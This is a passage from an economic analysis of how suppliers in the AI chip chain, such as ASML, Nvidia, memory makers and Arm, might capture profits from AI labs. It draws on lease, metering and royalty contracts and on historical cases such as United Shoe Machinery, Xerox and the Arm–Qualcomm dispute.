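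Nishball and colleagues give two reasons why competition won't take away the labs' profits. Customers will pay extra for the best model, and computing is so scarce that no single lab can serve everybody, which removes the motive for a price war. But scarcity may protect the labs' profits only temporarily, because they mostly don't own the processors. If a shortage of processors keeps token prices up, the extra income is scarcity rent. A lab that rented capacity at last year's price can collect this rent until its contract ends, when the owner of the processors can charge more to capture it.

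### How far to trust the estimate

SemiAnalysis builds its margins from estimates of what a token sells for and what it costs to produce. For the selling price it begins with Anthropic's price list and adjusts for how people use the model. Opus 4.7 cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, but only $0.50 per million for text that the system had recently processed and stored. In SemiAnalysis's own coding work, the model read about 300 tokens for each one it wrote, and over 90 percent of what it read came from storage. At exactly 90 percent, the average price per million tokens is:

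(270 × $0.50 + 30 × $5 + 1 × $25) / 301 ≈ $1.03

This is close to the firm's own figure of $0.99, but the result depends on the pattern of use. If 80 percent of the reading came from storage, the average price would be $1.48, nearly 50 percent higher.

Costs are harder to check. SemiAnalysis's published speed tests use DeepSeek R1, a model anyone can download, and Claude may perform differently. Anthropic also runs its models on chips designed by Amazon and Google, and the terms it pays are not public. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed models behind its estimates, so only its customers can examine them, including investors who want to know where profit is going next. The firm was also spending on Claude at a rate of almost $11 million a year, so it knows heavy use firsthand, but other businesses may not get the same value from a token.

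Its revenue estimate, an annual rate of $44 billion or $11 billion a quarter, has held up well. Fortune reported that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 47 percent above the second quarter's, which puts the second quarter at roughly $11.6 billion. No similar check is available for the 70 percent margin.

Labs were not capturing "all the value", as has been claimed. Nvidia had operating income of $63.7 billion in the quarter to July 2026, over five times Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter. Nvidia's supposed restraint on prices also had limits. Its gross margin was 73.4 percent in the quarter to October 2025 and 74.8 percent a year later, while memory became far more expensive. A company with a 75 percent margin charges four times its costs, so if the memory in a system costs $10 more, the company must raise the price by $40 to keep its margin. Nvidia passed the benefit of better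 performance on to the labs, but it evidently protected its margin as its costs changed. The mix of products also affects that margin.

### What Anthropic's filing adds

Six months later, Anthropic's filing showed a lab in a less favourable position. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit in the second, and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Some of the gain that SemiAnalysis described had apparently gone back upstream to the owners of spare processors. This would happen first in short contracts, because their prices follow the market.

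The loss is compatible with a high margin on inference, because that margin excludes training, research and most salaries. If Anthropic still had a 70 percent margin on all $17 billion of its revenue, its gross profit was $11.9 billion and its other operating costs were about $12.5 billion. Part of that spending pays for the next model, and without a new model customers would eventually go to a rival. Much of the labs' inference profit is therefore quasi-rent, and a supplier that took all of it would take money the labs need to stay in business.

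The same filing recorded a net loss of $23.3 billion, but most of this was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which doesn't affect how the lab and its suppliers divide their income. Anthropic's commitments to spend about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure, matter more. They equal 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Long commitments can protect a lab from the prices it was paying for short-term capacity. But the lab still owes the money if its own prices fall, so the suppliers may have secured income from AI without sharing the risk that AI earns less than expected.

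One lab's results over two quarters are too little evidence to show where profit is going, but they suggest that a lab's margin depends heavily on when it signed its computing contracts, so the May figure is a poor guide to how profits will be divided in the long run.

### ASML's idea of a fair share

ASML could have charged scarcity prices before any of these companies did, but for a long time it chose not to. On its first-quarter 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked whether it would use its pricing power. According to MBI Deep Dives' *ASML 2Q'26*, management answered that its pricing was "not based on the squeeze" its customers were in. Management said ASML compared each machine with the previous generation and took what it considered a fair share of the improvement. It added that it would find it hard to explain charging memory makers more than processor makers, and that customers kept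 paying the same prices when times were bad.

One quarter later the emphasis had changed. Dassen said that because customers were getting more value, ASML had the potential to "capture a larger share of that value", or at least "our share of that larger value", as quoted in Bits&Chips' *ASML raises tool prices on soaring chip ASPs*. The two goals imply different prices. Suppose a machine adds €500 million to a chipmaker's income over its life and ASML charges €200 million for it, or 40 percent. If AI demand then raises the machine's value to €800 million, ASML would have to charge €320 million to keep the same share, or €400 million to raise its share to half. If the price depended only on throughput, it would stay at €200 million and ASML's share would fall to 25 percent.

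Prices would have risen somewhat even under the old approach. ASML plans to introduce a version of its main EUV machine in 2027 that processes 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, according to *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). A proportional price increase would be 13 percent. Tom's Hardware expects a successor in 2029 to exceed 300 wafers an hour. The 2026 negotiations were about how much ASML could charge on top of increases for such improvements, and ASML has not published the result.

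Meanwhile, ASML has earned money from upgrades to existing machines without waiting for new prices. According to Dassen, these upgrades were the main reason ASML's gross margin rose from 54.0 percent in the second quarter (ASML, *Q2 2026 financial results*, 2026) to 57.5 percent in the third. Chipmakers were buying the upgrades faster than ASML had forecast.

### Why ASML and TSMC held back

ASML has few customers and they are powerful, which may explain why it held back on price but not why it stopped, since it had just as few customers before. TSMC owns the world's largest fleet of standard EUV machines and needs many more for its factories in Taiwan, the United States and Japan. Tom's Hardware points out that a higher price accepted now could become the baseline for dozens or hundreds of later machines, so TSMC had a strong reason to fight it. ASML had still finished the talks by October.

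By October, chipmakers were telling ASML that their own supply would fall short of demand until at least 2028, so they stood to lose more than before by delaying an agreement. In the bargaining model, this should raise the price even if neither side negotiates harder. The evidence is consistent with this, but it is impossible to say how much of its bargaining power ASML used without knowing the size of the price increase.

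ASML also had reason to restrain its prices because it needed chipmakers to adopt its new machines. Instead of buying High-NA machines, chipmakers can expose a wafer several times with ASML's older standard machines, which limits what ASML can charge for High-NA. On the July call, UBS analyst Francois Bouvignies raised TSMC's view that High-NA was too expensive. ASML's management replied that the system would save customers money once it matured, and said the same had been true of standard EUV in 2018 and 2019.

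This motive explains caution over a new machine's price, but it does not explain well the low prices of standard machines in 2026. If anything, raising the price of standard machines would make High-NA more attractive, though Bits&Chips reports that ASML's management denied that this was the purpose of the price increase. ASML probably also has less need to win customers over now. By October, Samsung had announced that it would use High-NA in mass production from 2028, and TSMC had confirmed plans to do so around 2030.

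ASML attributes its stable prices to long relationships with its customers. A stable price works like insurance. A chipmaker might pay €200 million for a machine in good years and bad, instead of €260 million in a boom and €140 million in a slump, which makes it easier for both sides to plan factories years ahead. But the arrangement depends on ASML holding its price during a boom, and ASML raised the price when one arrived, within months of describing the policy. The increase didn't apply to existing orders, which may cover much of the output for 2027 and early 2028, according to Tom's Hardware, so the relationships seem mainly to have delayed it.

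TSMC's restraint on prices is easy to exaggerate. Its net profit rose 68.7 percent in the year to the third quarter while revenue in Taiwan dollars rose 50.9 percent, and Hsiao counted foundry work among the services that became more expensive in 2026. Still, TSMC could presumably have charged much more for its scarcest capacity. Nishball and colleagues suggest it could at least have asked for larger prepayments. TSMC might reasonably prefer to keep its customers for the next several generations of chips, since its factories cost so much that it needs them full long after the shortage ends. If so, what SemiAnalysis calls an error may be a choice to earn more later rather than now, but there is not enough evidence to tell which it is.

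Political exposure is the hardest explanation to test. ASML did not mention it when discussing prices in 2026, but a company worried about governments would have little reason to say so on a call with investors. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, and trade restrictions could reduce those sales, so it needs political goodwill, but we don't know whether that need has ever lowered a price.

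The evidence for Nvidia is somewhat better. Nishball and colleagues argue that Nvidia has more room to charge customers different prices for memory than for processors, because competition regulators worry about its processors. They estimate that Nvidia would pay about $10 a gigabyte for a new type of memory module and could resell it for $25, a 60 percent margin. Nvidia already does something similar with networking equipment. In SemiAnalysis's survey of cloud providers, one of its switches could cost a neocloud twice what a large cloud company paid. Large cloud companies can design their own networks and neoclouds usually can't, which is enough to explain the difference without regulators playing a part. Paying 94 percent more for networking also raises a cluster's total capital cost by only about 10 percent.

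### Memory prices rose at once

Memory makers faced the same surge in demand and raised their prices sixfold. They sell a largely standard product under contracts whose prices are reset often, so a shortage raises prices within months. Being a large buyer offers limited protection. Nishball and colleagues describe Nvidia as arguably the most important customer in memory, with a long-term agreement for the new modules, but they estimated that Nvidia was paying about $8 a gigabyte in the first quarter of 2026 and that the price could pass $13 by the end of the year.

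The memory in these modules is closely related to phone memory and draws on the same constrained supply. At the start of 2026, phone makers were paying $6 to $7 a gigabyte. When Nvidia asked for a discount, a memory maker therefore had a good alternative in selling to phone makers, and that alternative improved as phone memory prices rose. ASML has no comparable second market for its EUV machines. If TSMC refuses one, ASML can only sell it to another of the same few chipmakers.

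High memory prices are also funding new factories that should eventually bring those prices down. In July, ASML expected its machine sales to memory makers to grow by over 75 percent in 2026, compared with over 25 percent for makers of advanced processors. Memory accounted for 49 percent of its machine sales in the second quarter. The new factories will open in stages over the coming years, and if demand slows before then, prices could fall as abruptly as they rose. ASML charged memory makers no more than other customers, so the memory makers kept most of the gain from their price increase.

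### What 1 percent would bring in

A royalty would let a supplier share in such gains without renegotiating its prices. The amount it earned would depend greatly on whose sales the royalty covered. The table shows what ASML would collect from a hypothetical 1 percent royalty on either Anthropic's revenue or Nvidia's data-centre sales, which were $107.6 billion in the latest quarter, and compares it with ASML's own quarterly sales of about $13.4 billion. The last column gives the price increase on standard EUV machines that would raise the same amount, assuming ASML sells 65 a year at $195 million each, the lowest price Tom's Hardware gives for current models.

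| Royalty base | Quarterly sales | 1% of sales | Relative to ASML's sales | Equivalent rise in EUV price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $17bn | $170m | 1.3% | 5% |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales | $107.6bn | $1.08bn | 8% | 34% |

ASML would hardly need a new kind of contract to collect $170 million. It could add about $10 million to the price of each machine, without auditing anybody's accounts. To match a royalty on Nvidia's sales, it would have to raise the price by about $66 million a machine, which memory makers and every other buyer would have to pay too. A royalty could spare customers who earn nothing from AI, but ASML sells nothing directly to Nvidia and would probably have to collect it through TSMC. Nvidia is better placed to charge its own customers this way, and has begun taking a share of revenue from some of them.

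Nvidia could also afford the charge more easily than Anthropic. It would take 1.4 percent of Nvidia's operating income, while it would have increased Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss by 30 percent, to $737 million. A 1 percent royalty on labs would bring in as much as one on Nvidia would now only if the labs' combined revenue were more than six times Anthropic's. That is quite possible, given that Anthropic grew twelvefold in a year. But labs growing that fast would need many more processors, so Nvidia's sales would probably have grown as well.

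## Charging by use: leases, meters and revenue shares

A 1 percent royalty on sales is one of several contracts that would tie a supplier's income to its customers' business. These contracts differ in how much risk the supplier takes, what has to be measured, and how much they discourage the customer from using the machine.

### Five contracts for the same machine

Suppose one firm sells an AI service and needs a supplier's machine to produce it. Customers buy 100 − P units, as in the earlier examples, and the firm's other costs are €20 a unit. If the firm owns the machine outright, it sells 40 units at €60 and earns €1,600 before the cost of the machine. Each contract in the table brings the supplier €600 when demand is 100 − P. The last two columns show what each side would get if demand fell to 60 − P after they signed.

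| Contract | What they must measure | Units sold | Buyer's profit | Supplier's income in a slump | Buyer's profit in a slump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright sale for €600 | Nothing | 40 | €1,000 | €600 | −€200 |
| €250 upfront plus €10 a unit | Units | 35 | €975 | €400 | −€25 |
| Royalty of €20 a unit | Units | 30 | €900 | €200 | €100 |
| 25.9% of revenue | Sales income | 36.5 | €988 | €186 | €202 |
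| 37.5% of profit | Sales income and costs | 40 | €1,000 | €150 | €250 |

With an outright sale, the buyer carries all the risk, and the price of the machine doesn't affect how many units the buyer sells. A royalty adds €20 to the cost of every unit, so the buyer raises its price to €70 and sells only 30. The supplier still gets €600, but the buyer is €100 worse off and its customers pay more. A smaller royalty with an upfront fee does less harm but leaves more of the risk with the buyer.

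The revenue share does less harm than the royalty here because the charge on each unit falls when the buyer lowers its price. The profit share doesn't change output, since the output that maximizes the whole profit also maximizes 62.5 percent of it, but it exposes the supplier to part of the risk that the buyer's costs will rise.

A revenue share is much more harmful when margins are thin. If a service earns €100 and costs €80 to run, a 25 percent revenue share takes €25, turning a €20 profit into a €5 loss. The firm closes the service and the supplier gets nothing. A 25 percent profit share would take €5 and leave the firm €15, so the service would keep running. A revenue share makes a service unprofitable when the service's profit margin is below the supplier's percentage, unless the firm can raise its price. In this example, the firm would need to earn almost €107 from the same number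 of sales to break even.

A profit share is difficult to arrange because the parties must agree on what counts as profit. A 25% share of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been $4.25 billion, and the same share of its estimated gross profit on inference would have been about $3 billion. A share of its operating profit would have been nothing, because it made a loss. A customer can also lower its reported profit by spending more on research or by overpaying a related company for computing.

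### Why heavy users pay more

Charging by use can also bring in more money than any single price. Suppose a machine costs €100 to make. A large factory would use it on 100,000 items a year and pay up to €1,000 for it, while a small one would use it on 20,000 items and pay up to €200. If the supplier sells at €1,000, only the large factory buys and the supplier makes a profit of €900. If it sells at €200, both buy and its profit is €200. If it charges one cent an item instead, it collects €1,200 from the two factories and its profit is €1,000.

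Economists call charging by use "metering", a form of price discrimination. Heavy use shows that a customer values the machine more, so the supplier does not need to know anything else about the customer. Leasing helps because the supplier still owns the machine and can forbid resale. *The Leasing Monopolist* (Wiley, Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 1990) gives an example of the resale that leasing prevents, in which a marginal sandal maker buys a machine cheaply and resells it to a profitable boot maker.

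Metering works well only if each use is worth about the same to different customers, and in AI it often isn't. A free chatbot may need far more processor time than a program that helps design drugs, yet earn far less. A usage charge could then fall most heavily on the customer least able to pay, and the supplier would do better with a share of revenue.

Wiley and colleagues point out that a usage charge also works as partial insurance, because a customer with few orders pays little. Charging by use therefore doesn't prove that a supplier is discriminating, though the same contract can both insure and discriminate.

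### Coase's reason to lease

A monopolist may prefer leasing to selling even if every customer uses the machine equally. Ronald Coase argued in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972) that the maker of a durable good competes with its own future sales. Once it has sold to the customers who will pay most, it gains by cutting the price for everyone else. The first customers expect this and refuse to pay the high price. If the monopolist can change its price quickly enough, it ends up charging little more than cost.

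Bulow's *Durable-Goods Monopolists* (1982) simplified the problem to two periods. For example, suppose machines last two years and cost nothing to make, and customers would rent 100 − P of them each year at an annual rent of €P. A lessor rents out 50 machines at €50 in both years and earns €5,000. A seller could earn the same amount by selling 50 machines at €100 and then stopping. But after selling 50, it could earn another €625 by selling 25 more at €25, so buyers don't believe it will stop and won't pay €100. The best it can do is sell 40 machines at €90 in the first year and 30 at €30 in the second, for a total of €4,500.

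A lessor has no such temptation, because extra machines would lower the rent on the ones it already owns. McAfee (2019) compares renting to a promise that early customers will get terms no worse than later ones. Coase also suggested offering to buy machines back at a set price, or making them less durable. In Bulow's model, a monopolist that has to sell chooses to make its product less durable.

Wiley and colleagues note that the problem largely disappears when new buyers keep arriving or products soon become obsolete. AI chips meet both conditions, so suppliers of AI hardware have little reason to lease at present. Nvidia's customers come back for each new generation because it produces tokens much more cheaply. Shortages can keep older chips valuable, though, as the 40 percent rise in H100 rents showed.

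Lithography machines last longer, and their owners can improve them. According to the financial performance section of ASML's 2025 annual report, a substantial part of its EUV revenue moved from new systems to upgrades of machines already in factories. But ASML can't flood the market while it can't fill its orders, and its customers would lose more by waiting for lower prices than they could hope to save. *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs* (Kahn, 1986) shows that a monopolist whose costs rise with output still produces more than it would if it could commit to its output in advance, although the effect is weaker than in Coase's case. The problem could return once ASML has expanded and demand slows, when many durable machines will already be in use.

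Leasing also leaves the supplier owning machines that may lose value, for example if new competition leads to a price war. *Concurrent Renting and Selling in a Durable-Goods Monopoly under Threat of Entry* (Bucovetsky and Chilton, 1986) finds that a monopolist expecting a rival should sell some machines and rent out others. Nvidia also reaches many users through cloud companies. *Marketing Channels and the Durable Goods Monopolist* (Purohit, 1995) models a monopolist that depends on intermediaries and finds that it prefers those that sell its product to those that rent it out.

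### Boulton and Watt's share of the coal

Suppliers have been charging by results since at least the 1770s, when Matthew Boulton and James Watt began claiming a third of the value of the coal their steam engines saved. In one calculation for a Cornish mine, an older engine would have burned 2,938 bushels of coal in 30 days and theirs burned 2,509, a saving of about 196 tons a year. With coal at £1 a ton, the partners' third came to about £65 a year.

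The charge rose with the engine's value to each customer. A Cornish mine, which had to bring in its coal by sea, saved more money than a mine beside a colliery and therefore paid more. But the two sides had to agree on how much coal the mine's old engine would have burned. Mine owners found the method too complicated, and the partners often settled for fixed payments.

Collecting the money was also difficult. The Hopkin Thomas Project's *Capital and Labour* describes Boulton, under pressure from the firm's bank, urging Watt to collect payment for engines already working in Cornwall, but Watt could not. Some owners used engines that infringed the patent, and the partners sued. Grace's Guide records that the suit led to a survey of the performance of every engine in Cornwall in 1798. The patent expired in 1800, which ended the partners' claim to new payments.

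### United Shoe Machinery's leases

United Shoe Machinery had a more elaborate system. It supplied over 75 percent of the American demand for shoe machinery and offered its most important machines only on lease. The federal district court's 1953 opinion in *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp* includes a standard lease. For a machine that attached wooden heels, the factory paid $1.25 a month, one cent for each pair of shoes, and up to $6 more if it made fewer than 2,500 pairs in a month. A factory making 10,000 pairs owed $101.25 for the month, and one making 1,000 pairs owed $14.85.

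United could attach counters to its machines and inspect them at any time. The factory also had to keep its own records, and United could require the operators to sign daily counts. Its repairmen visited often, at no separate charge for their work, so United knew a great deal about its customers' business.

The leases ran for ten years. A "full capacity clause" required the factory to use United's machine for all the work it could do, and United enforced this when a customer used a competitor's machine instead. Customers also paid more to return a machine early if they were replacing it with a rival's.

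Even so, the court found no evidence of a monopoly profit on the business as a whole. From 1925 to 1949, United earned about 10 percent after tax on its invested capital, close to the average for 72 other makers of durable equipment. The meter helped United collect its money, but the customer's next-best machine limited the rate it could charge. Returns on individual machines varied widely. At 1950 rates, United would take 2.2 years to recover its investment in a welt-sewing machine that had virtually no competitor, and 6 years for a sole-attaching machine that competed with a company called Compo. United also cut the charge on one heel-attaching model from one cent a pair in 1922 to a quarter of a cent in 1935, when Compo offered that rate. It raised the charge again after the competition had almost gone.

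Judge Charles Wyzanski ruled that the leases had helped United monopolise the market. The court's *Final Decree* (1953) required United to offer for sale every machine it leased, limited leases to five years, and banned the full capacity clause. United had to charge separately for repairs. It could still charge per pair, but could not set a minimum charge.

Wyzanski (1967), in *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corporation*, reviewed the results. United's market share had fallen from about 85 percent to 62 percent by 1963, and the number of its machines on lease had dropped from 91,000 to 26,000. Factories had bought over 53,000 machines they had previously rented, creating an active second-hand market. New ways of attaching soles, in which United was weaker, also contributed to its decline. Factories still leased about 90 percent of the machines United shipped, mainly because they lacked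 capital or wanted to be able to return them. After further litigation, United agreed to sell enough assets to reduce its market share to a third.

Wiley and colleagues think the 1953 ruling was a mistake. They argue that leasing spread risk and gave United good reason to keep its machines running, and that customers had asked for the ten-year term. That term also counts against Coase's explanation, because a long lease is much like a sale. If Coase's problem had been the reason for the leases, shortening them would have increased United's power. The extra charge for switching to a rival is the hardest part of the ruling to dismiss, because United's president testified that the full capacity clause deterred customers from switching.

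### IBM and Xerox

IBM also refused to sell its machines. According to the Justice Department, the government alleged that IBM leased tabulating machines at a single price that included repairs, and restricted what customers could do with them. By 1955 IBM was leasing computers the same way. A 1956 consent decree required it to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease. The sale price had to bear a commercially reasonable relationship to the lease charge (Federal Register, 1996). Otherwise IBM could have set a price so high that nobody would buy.

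Most customers continued to rent, but independent companies began buying IBM machines and leasing them out themselves. The Justice Department (1996) credited the decree with creating a market in used equipment that limited IBM's power, and agreed to end the decree's remaining provisions over five years. IBM had already begun selling more machines in the 1970s because it feared that new technology would suddenly make its rental fleet obsolete, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Wiley and colleagues. A company leasing out AI processors would run the same risk.

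Xerox put a counter on its 914 copier, launched in 1959. Strategyzer's *Xerox business model* lists the machine at $29,500 to buy or $95 a month to lease, with 2,000 free copies a month and a charge of 4 cents for each one after that. An office making 10,000 copies in a month would have paid $415. The low starting price persuaded offices to try an unfamiliar machine, and Xerox earned more from those that came to depend on it.

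In 1975, Xerox accepted a consent decree from the Federal Trade Commission, which had listed the company's lease-only policy among its violations of competition law. The decree also opened Xerox's patents to rivals, and competition weakened its hold on the market. Charging by the copy continued, as in the University of Illinois' *Cost-Per-Click (CPC) Program for Rental Copiers*, whose price per copy includes repairs, parts and labour. When several vendors compete, such a charge may do little more than cover the cost of service, so a supplier can go on charging by use long after it stops earning rents.

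### Intel's locked features

Intel tried to collect further payments on chips it had already sold. Under a programme called Intel On Demand, it shipped some server processors with certain features turned off and charged customers to activate them. According to HPCwire's *Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash* (2023), Intel's Ronak Singhal argued that customers often didn't know at first whether their software would use these features. The programme let them avoid paying for features they didn't need.

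The programme attracted few customers. Intel archived the programme's public software in November 2025, a sign that development had ended, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. TechPowerUp's *Intel Kills Pay-to-Use "Software Defined Silicon" Initiative* suggests that the largest cloud companies saw little sense in paying again for chips they had already bought. TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement* reports that an earlier Intel scheme, which sold codes to unlock extra memory cache on a consumer processor, had also failed quickly.

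Customers' dislike of paying twice probably explains only part of Intel's failure. Server buyers could also choose AMD's processors, so Intel had much less power to insist on unusual terms than United had with its most important machines. A supplier with no close rival might succeed, although patent law can limit what it may charge after a sale.

### What AI suppliers would have to count

ASML could charge for each pass of a wafer through its machines, which already record their use. A machine that runs 6,500 hours a year at 220 wafers an hour makes 1.43 million passes. To collect €200 million from it over ten years, ignoring interest, ASML would have to charge about €14 a pass, or €280 for a wafer that needs 20 passes. Chipmakers would have a reason to replace some of those passes with work on older machines. ASML would also charge the same for a wafer of phone chips as for one of AI processors,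 unless its customers told it which was which. Some of ASML's income already rises with use. Its service sales grew in 2024 partly because some customers ran their machines harder, according to ASML's *2024 Financial performance section*.

Processor owners already charge by the chip-hour, which is easy to count but doesn't reflect improvements in what a chip can do. If better software doubles the number of tokens a processor produces in an hour, the customer keeps the gain until the hourly rate changes. A charge per token would capture part of the gain, but tokens vary greatly in value. At Opus 4.7's prices, a charge of $0.10 per million tokens would take 20 percent of Anthropic's revenue from tokens read from storage and 0.4 percent of its revenue from tokens written. Arm, a British chip designer, avoids these problems by collecting its royalties on chips.

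A supplier that takes a share of revenue needs to see its customer's accounts, and a lab may not want its prices known to a supplier that also works with its rivals. The 1953 decree against United partly solved this problem for patent licences. United could have an independent auditor inspect a licensee's records, but the auditor could tell United only how much it was owed. A neocloud that shares its revenue with Nvidia would be fairly simple to audit, since nearly all its income comes from renting out processors.

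A company that sells AI as part of something else is much harder to audit. Suppose it adds an assistant to its office software and raises the monthly price from €25 to €30, while also selling the assistant separately for €10. The AI revenue could be the €5 increase. It could also be €8.57, if the parties divide the €30 in proportion to the separate prices of the software (€25) and the assistant (€10). A supplier might claim a share of the whole €30, since customers might leave if the assistant were removed. With a 10 percent revenue share, the supplier would get €0.50, €0.86 or €3 a month for the same customer.

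Some of the most valuable uses of AI may produce no separate revenue. A bank that uses AI to process loans more cheaply still earns its income from interest. To charge for these savings, a supplier would have to estimate what the bank would have spent without AI, as Boulton and Watt had to estimate how much coal the old engine would have burned.

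## Arm: a royalty on every chip

Arm's customers count the chips they ship and pay a royalty on each one, so Arm can collect its money without knowing what a bank saves by using AI or what a lab charges for a token. The royalty pays for an instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor can carry out, and for designs of processor cores, the parts of a chip that carry them out. Software has to be translated into a processor's instruction set before it can run. Nearly all phones use Arm's, so a phone maker that chose another would need new versions of its software.

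The Chip Letter's *Qualcomm's RISC Pays Off; Arm's Dogs Don't Bark* explains the two main kinds of licence that Arm offers. A technology licence lets a company use a core Arm designed, while an architecture licence lets it design its own core that runs Arm's instruction set. With either licence, the company normally pays an upfront fee and then a royalty on each chip, usually a percentage of the chip's price.

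This royalty follows value more closely than ASML's charge for wafers per hour. If demand from AI doubles the price of a server processor, Arm's royalty on it doubles too. But some server processors are never sold. Amazon, for example, designs its Graviton processors for its own data centres and rents out time on them. For such chips the contract has to set a fixed fee or a notional price, so Arm's income may stay the same when the rental price rises.

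### What one chip pays

Arm's contracts keep its percentage rates confidential. The table therefore uses assumed prices and rates, for one phone processor and one data-centre processor.

| | Phone | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the chip | $60 | $2,000 |
| Royalty at 2% | $1.20 | $40 |
| Royalty at 5% | $3 | $100 |
| Royalty at 10% | $6 | $200 |
| Price of the finished phone or server | $500 | $20,000 |
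| 5% royalty as a share of that price | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The average royalty per chip is far lower than any of these. In the quarter to September 2026, Arm's customers reported shipping over 10 billion chips, according to 凤凰网's *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润1.30亿美元降45%* (2026), and Arm's royalties came to $670 million, or less than 7 cents a chip. Most of these chips are presumably cheap controllers for things like appliances and sensors, and Arm can't charge a dollar's royalty on a chip that sells for 50 cents. A year earlier, the average was about 7.3 cents on roughly 8.5 billion chips. It fell even though Arm was raising its rates on newer designs, probably because cheap chips made up more of the total.

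### Royalties in 2026

Arm's royalties reached a record $737 million in the quarter to December 2025 (Arm, 2026) but were lower in the latest two quarters. The 2024 licence figure below is revenue minus royalties.

| Quarter to | Royalties | Licences and other | Royalties as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $514m | $330m | 61% |
| September 2025 | $620m | $515m | 55% |
| December 2025 | $737m | $505m | 59% |
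| June 2026 | $715m | $574m | 55% |
| September 2026 | $670m | $773m | 46% |

Royalties grew 8 percent in the year to the latest quarter, while licence income grew 50 percent and supplied about five-sixths of the growth in revenue. *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties* (Hsiao, 2026) also describes this shift towards licensing. Licence income is less dependable than royalties because a few large deals can lift a single quarter.

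Arm's royalties were 7 percent below the $720.8 million that analysts had forecast, according to *〈財報〉Arm營收年增27%仍難振信心 權利金收入失色、盤後一度跌3.5%* (羅, 2026). Arm blamed the effect of memory prices on the phone market. Memory and processors are complements, so when memory makers raised their prices, some of the cost fell on Arm, which had no part in the negotiations. A supplier that earns royalties benefits when its customers do well, but it is also exposed to how other suppliers treat those customers.

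Arm's royalties from data centres doubled over the year. Arm did not give the amount, but it can be roughly estimated from the totals. If royalties from everything else stayed level, data centres accounted for the whole $50 million increase, so their royalties rose from $50 million to $100 million, or 15 percent of the total. If royalties from everything else fell by 10 percent, data centres now bring in about $204 million, or 30 percent. Either figure is small for a company that says its designs were in more than half of the servers at the largest cloud companies in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2024.

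### Attempts to charge more

Arm has been most successful at raising its rates when it offers something new. Arm (2025) credited part of that year's royalty growth to higher rates per chip on Armv9, the latest version of its architecture, and on its compute subsystems. A subsystem is a set of cores that Arm has already joined to the circuits around them, which leaves the customer less to design. According to Arm's results for September 2024, the first products to use one included Microsoft's Cobalt and Google's Axion server processors and MediaTek's Dimensity 9400 phone processor.

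Some of the higher rate pays for work that the customer used to do. Suppose a subsystem raises the royalty from $3 to $6 on a chip that sells 20 million units a year. The customer pays $60 million more a year, but comes out ahead if lower engineering costs and an earlier launch are worth more than that. Arm has to pay its own engineers to do the work, so its profit rises by less than its royalties.

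According to press reports in 2023, Arm had a more ambitious plan to base royalties on the price of the finished device instead of the chip. At the prices in the table, a 5 percent royalty would be $25 on the phone instead of $3 on the chip. Arm would then collect royalties on the value of the screen, the camera and the brand, none of which it contributed to. It would also have had to charge phone makers, many of which buy finished chips and don't need a licence. Arm still reports its rates per chip, so the plan evidently did not become its general practice.

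The third attempt became public through Arm's lawsuit against Qualcomm, a large maker of phone processors. The evidence included royalty increases of 300 to 400 percent, according to ABI Research's *Qualcomm Secures a Key Win in a Trial Against Arm*. An increase of 300 percent would take a $3 royalty to $12, a fifth of the price of a $60 chip. Arm's total royalties rose only 30 percent between September 2024 and September 2026, while the number of chips also grew, so it can't have imposed increases that large on most of its customers.

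### The Qualcomm lawsuits

Qualcomm bought the start-up Nuvia in 2021 for $1.4 billion. Nuvia had an architecture licence and was designing its own cores, which would let Qualcomm stop using Arm's cores. Arm sued in 2022. It claimed that Qualcomm had breached Nuvia's licence by continuing to use the designs and refusing to destroy them, according to *Qualcomm Wins Decisive Post-Trial Victory in High-Profile Licensing Dispute Against Arm*, an account by Qualcomm's lawyers, Paul, Weiss. Qualcomm had its own architecture licence, and ABI Research notes that internal Arm documents called this contract "bombproof".

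ABI Research also notes that Arm put its lost revenue at $50 million but asked the court to order the designs destroyed rather than award damages. Arm was collecting over $500 million in royalties a quarter, so $50 million was hardly worth suing a major customer over. It may have sued to avoid setting a precedent. If one chipmaker could replace Arm's cores by buying a small company, others might do the same.

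In December 2024 a jury in Delaware found for Qualcomm on two of three counts and could not agree on whether Nuvia had breached its licence. Judge Maryellen Noreika dismissed that claim in September 2025 and refused Arm a new trial, according to RCR Wireless News' *‘Full and final judgment’ reached in Qualcomm vs. Arm case*. The Star's *Arm plans to appeal final ruling in Qualcomm dispute* (2025) reported that Arm said it would appeal immediately.

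Qualcomm had meanwhile brought its own case, accusing Arm of withholding software patches and the tools for checking that a processor follows the architecture, and of refusing to offer commercially reasonable terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2*. On 13 October 2026 a jury found that Arm had breached Qualcomm's licence and intentionally interfered with its business relationship with Meta. It rejected the other four claims and awarded $1 for each of the two it accepted, as EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Wins Two Claims Against Arm, but Jury Awards Just $2* (2026) reported, and both companies declared victory.

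The award matters much less than a decision the judge had not yet made in late October. Qualcomm has asked to suspend its royalty payments to Arm for up to five years, according to Design & Reuse's *Qualcomm Wins Key Claims Against Arm, but Damages Total Just $2*. At the latest quarterly rate, a five-year suspension would cost Arm about $1.3 billion for every 10 percent of its royalties that come from Qualcomm.

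### Why the royalty stays small

In the latest quarter, Arm's royalties from all its customers equalled 0.6 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Its gross margin was 97 percent, well above Nvidia's, because a licence costs almost nothing to produce. But Arm spent 59 percent of its revenue on research and kept only 14 percent as operating profit. (On Arm's adjusted figures, which leave out share-based pay among other costs, the operating margin was 44 percent.) Arm is an extreme example of why a high gross margin is little evidence of rent.

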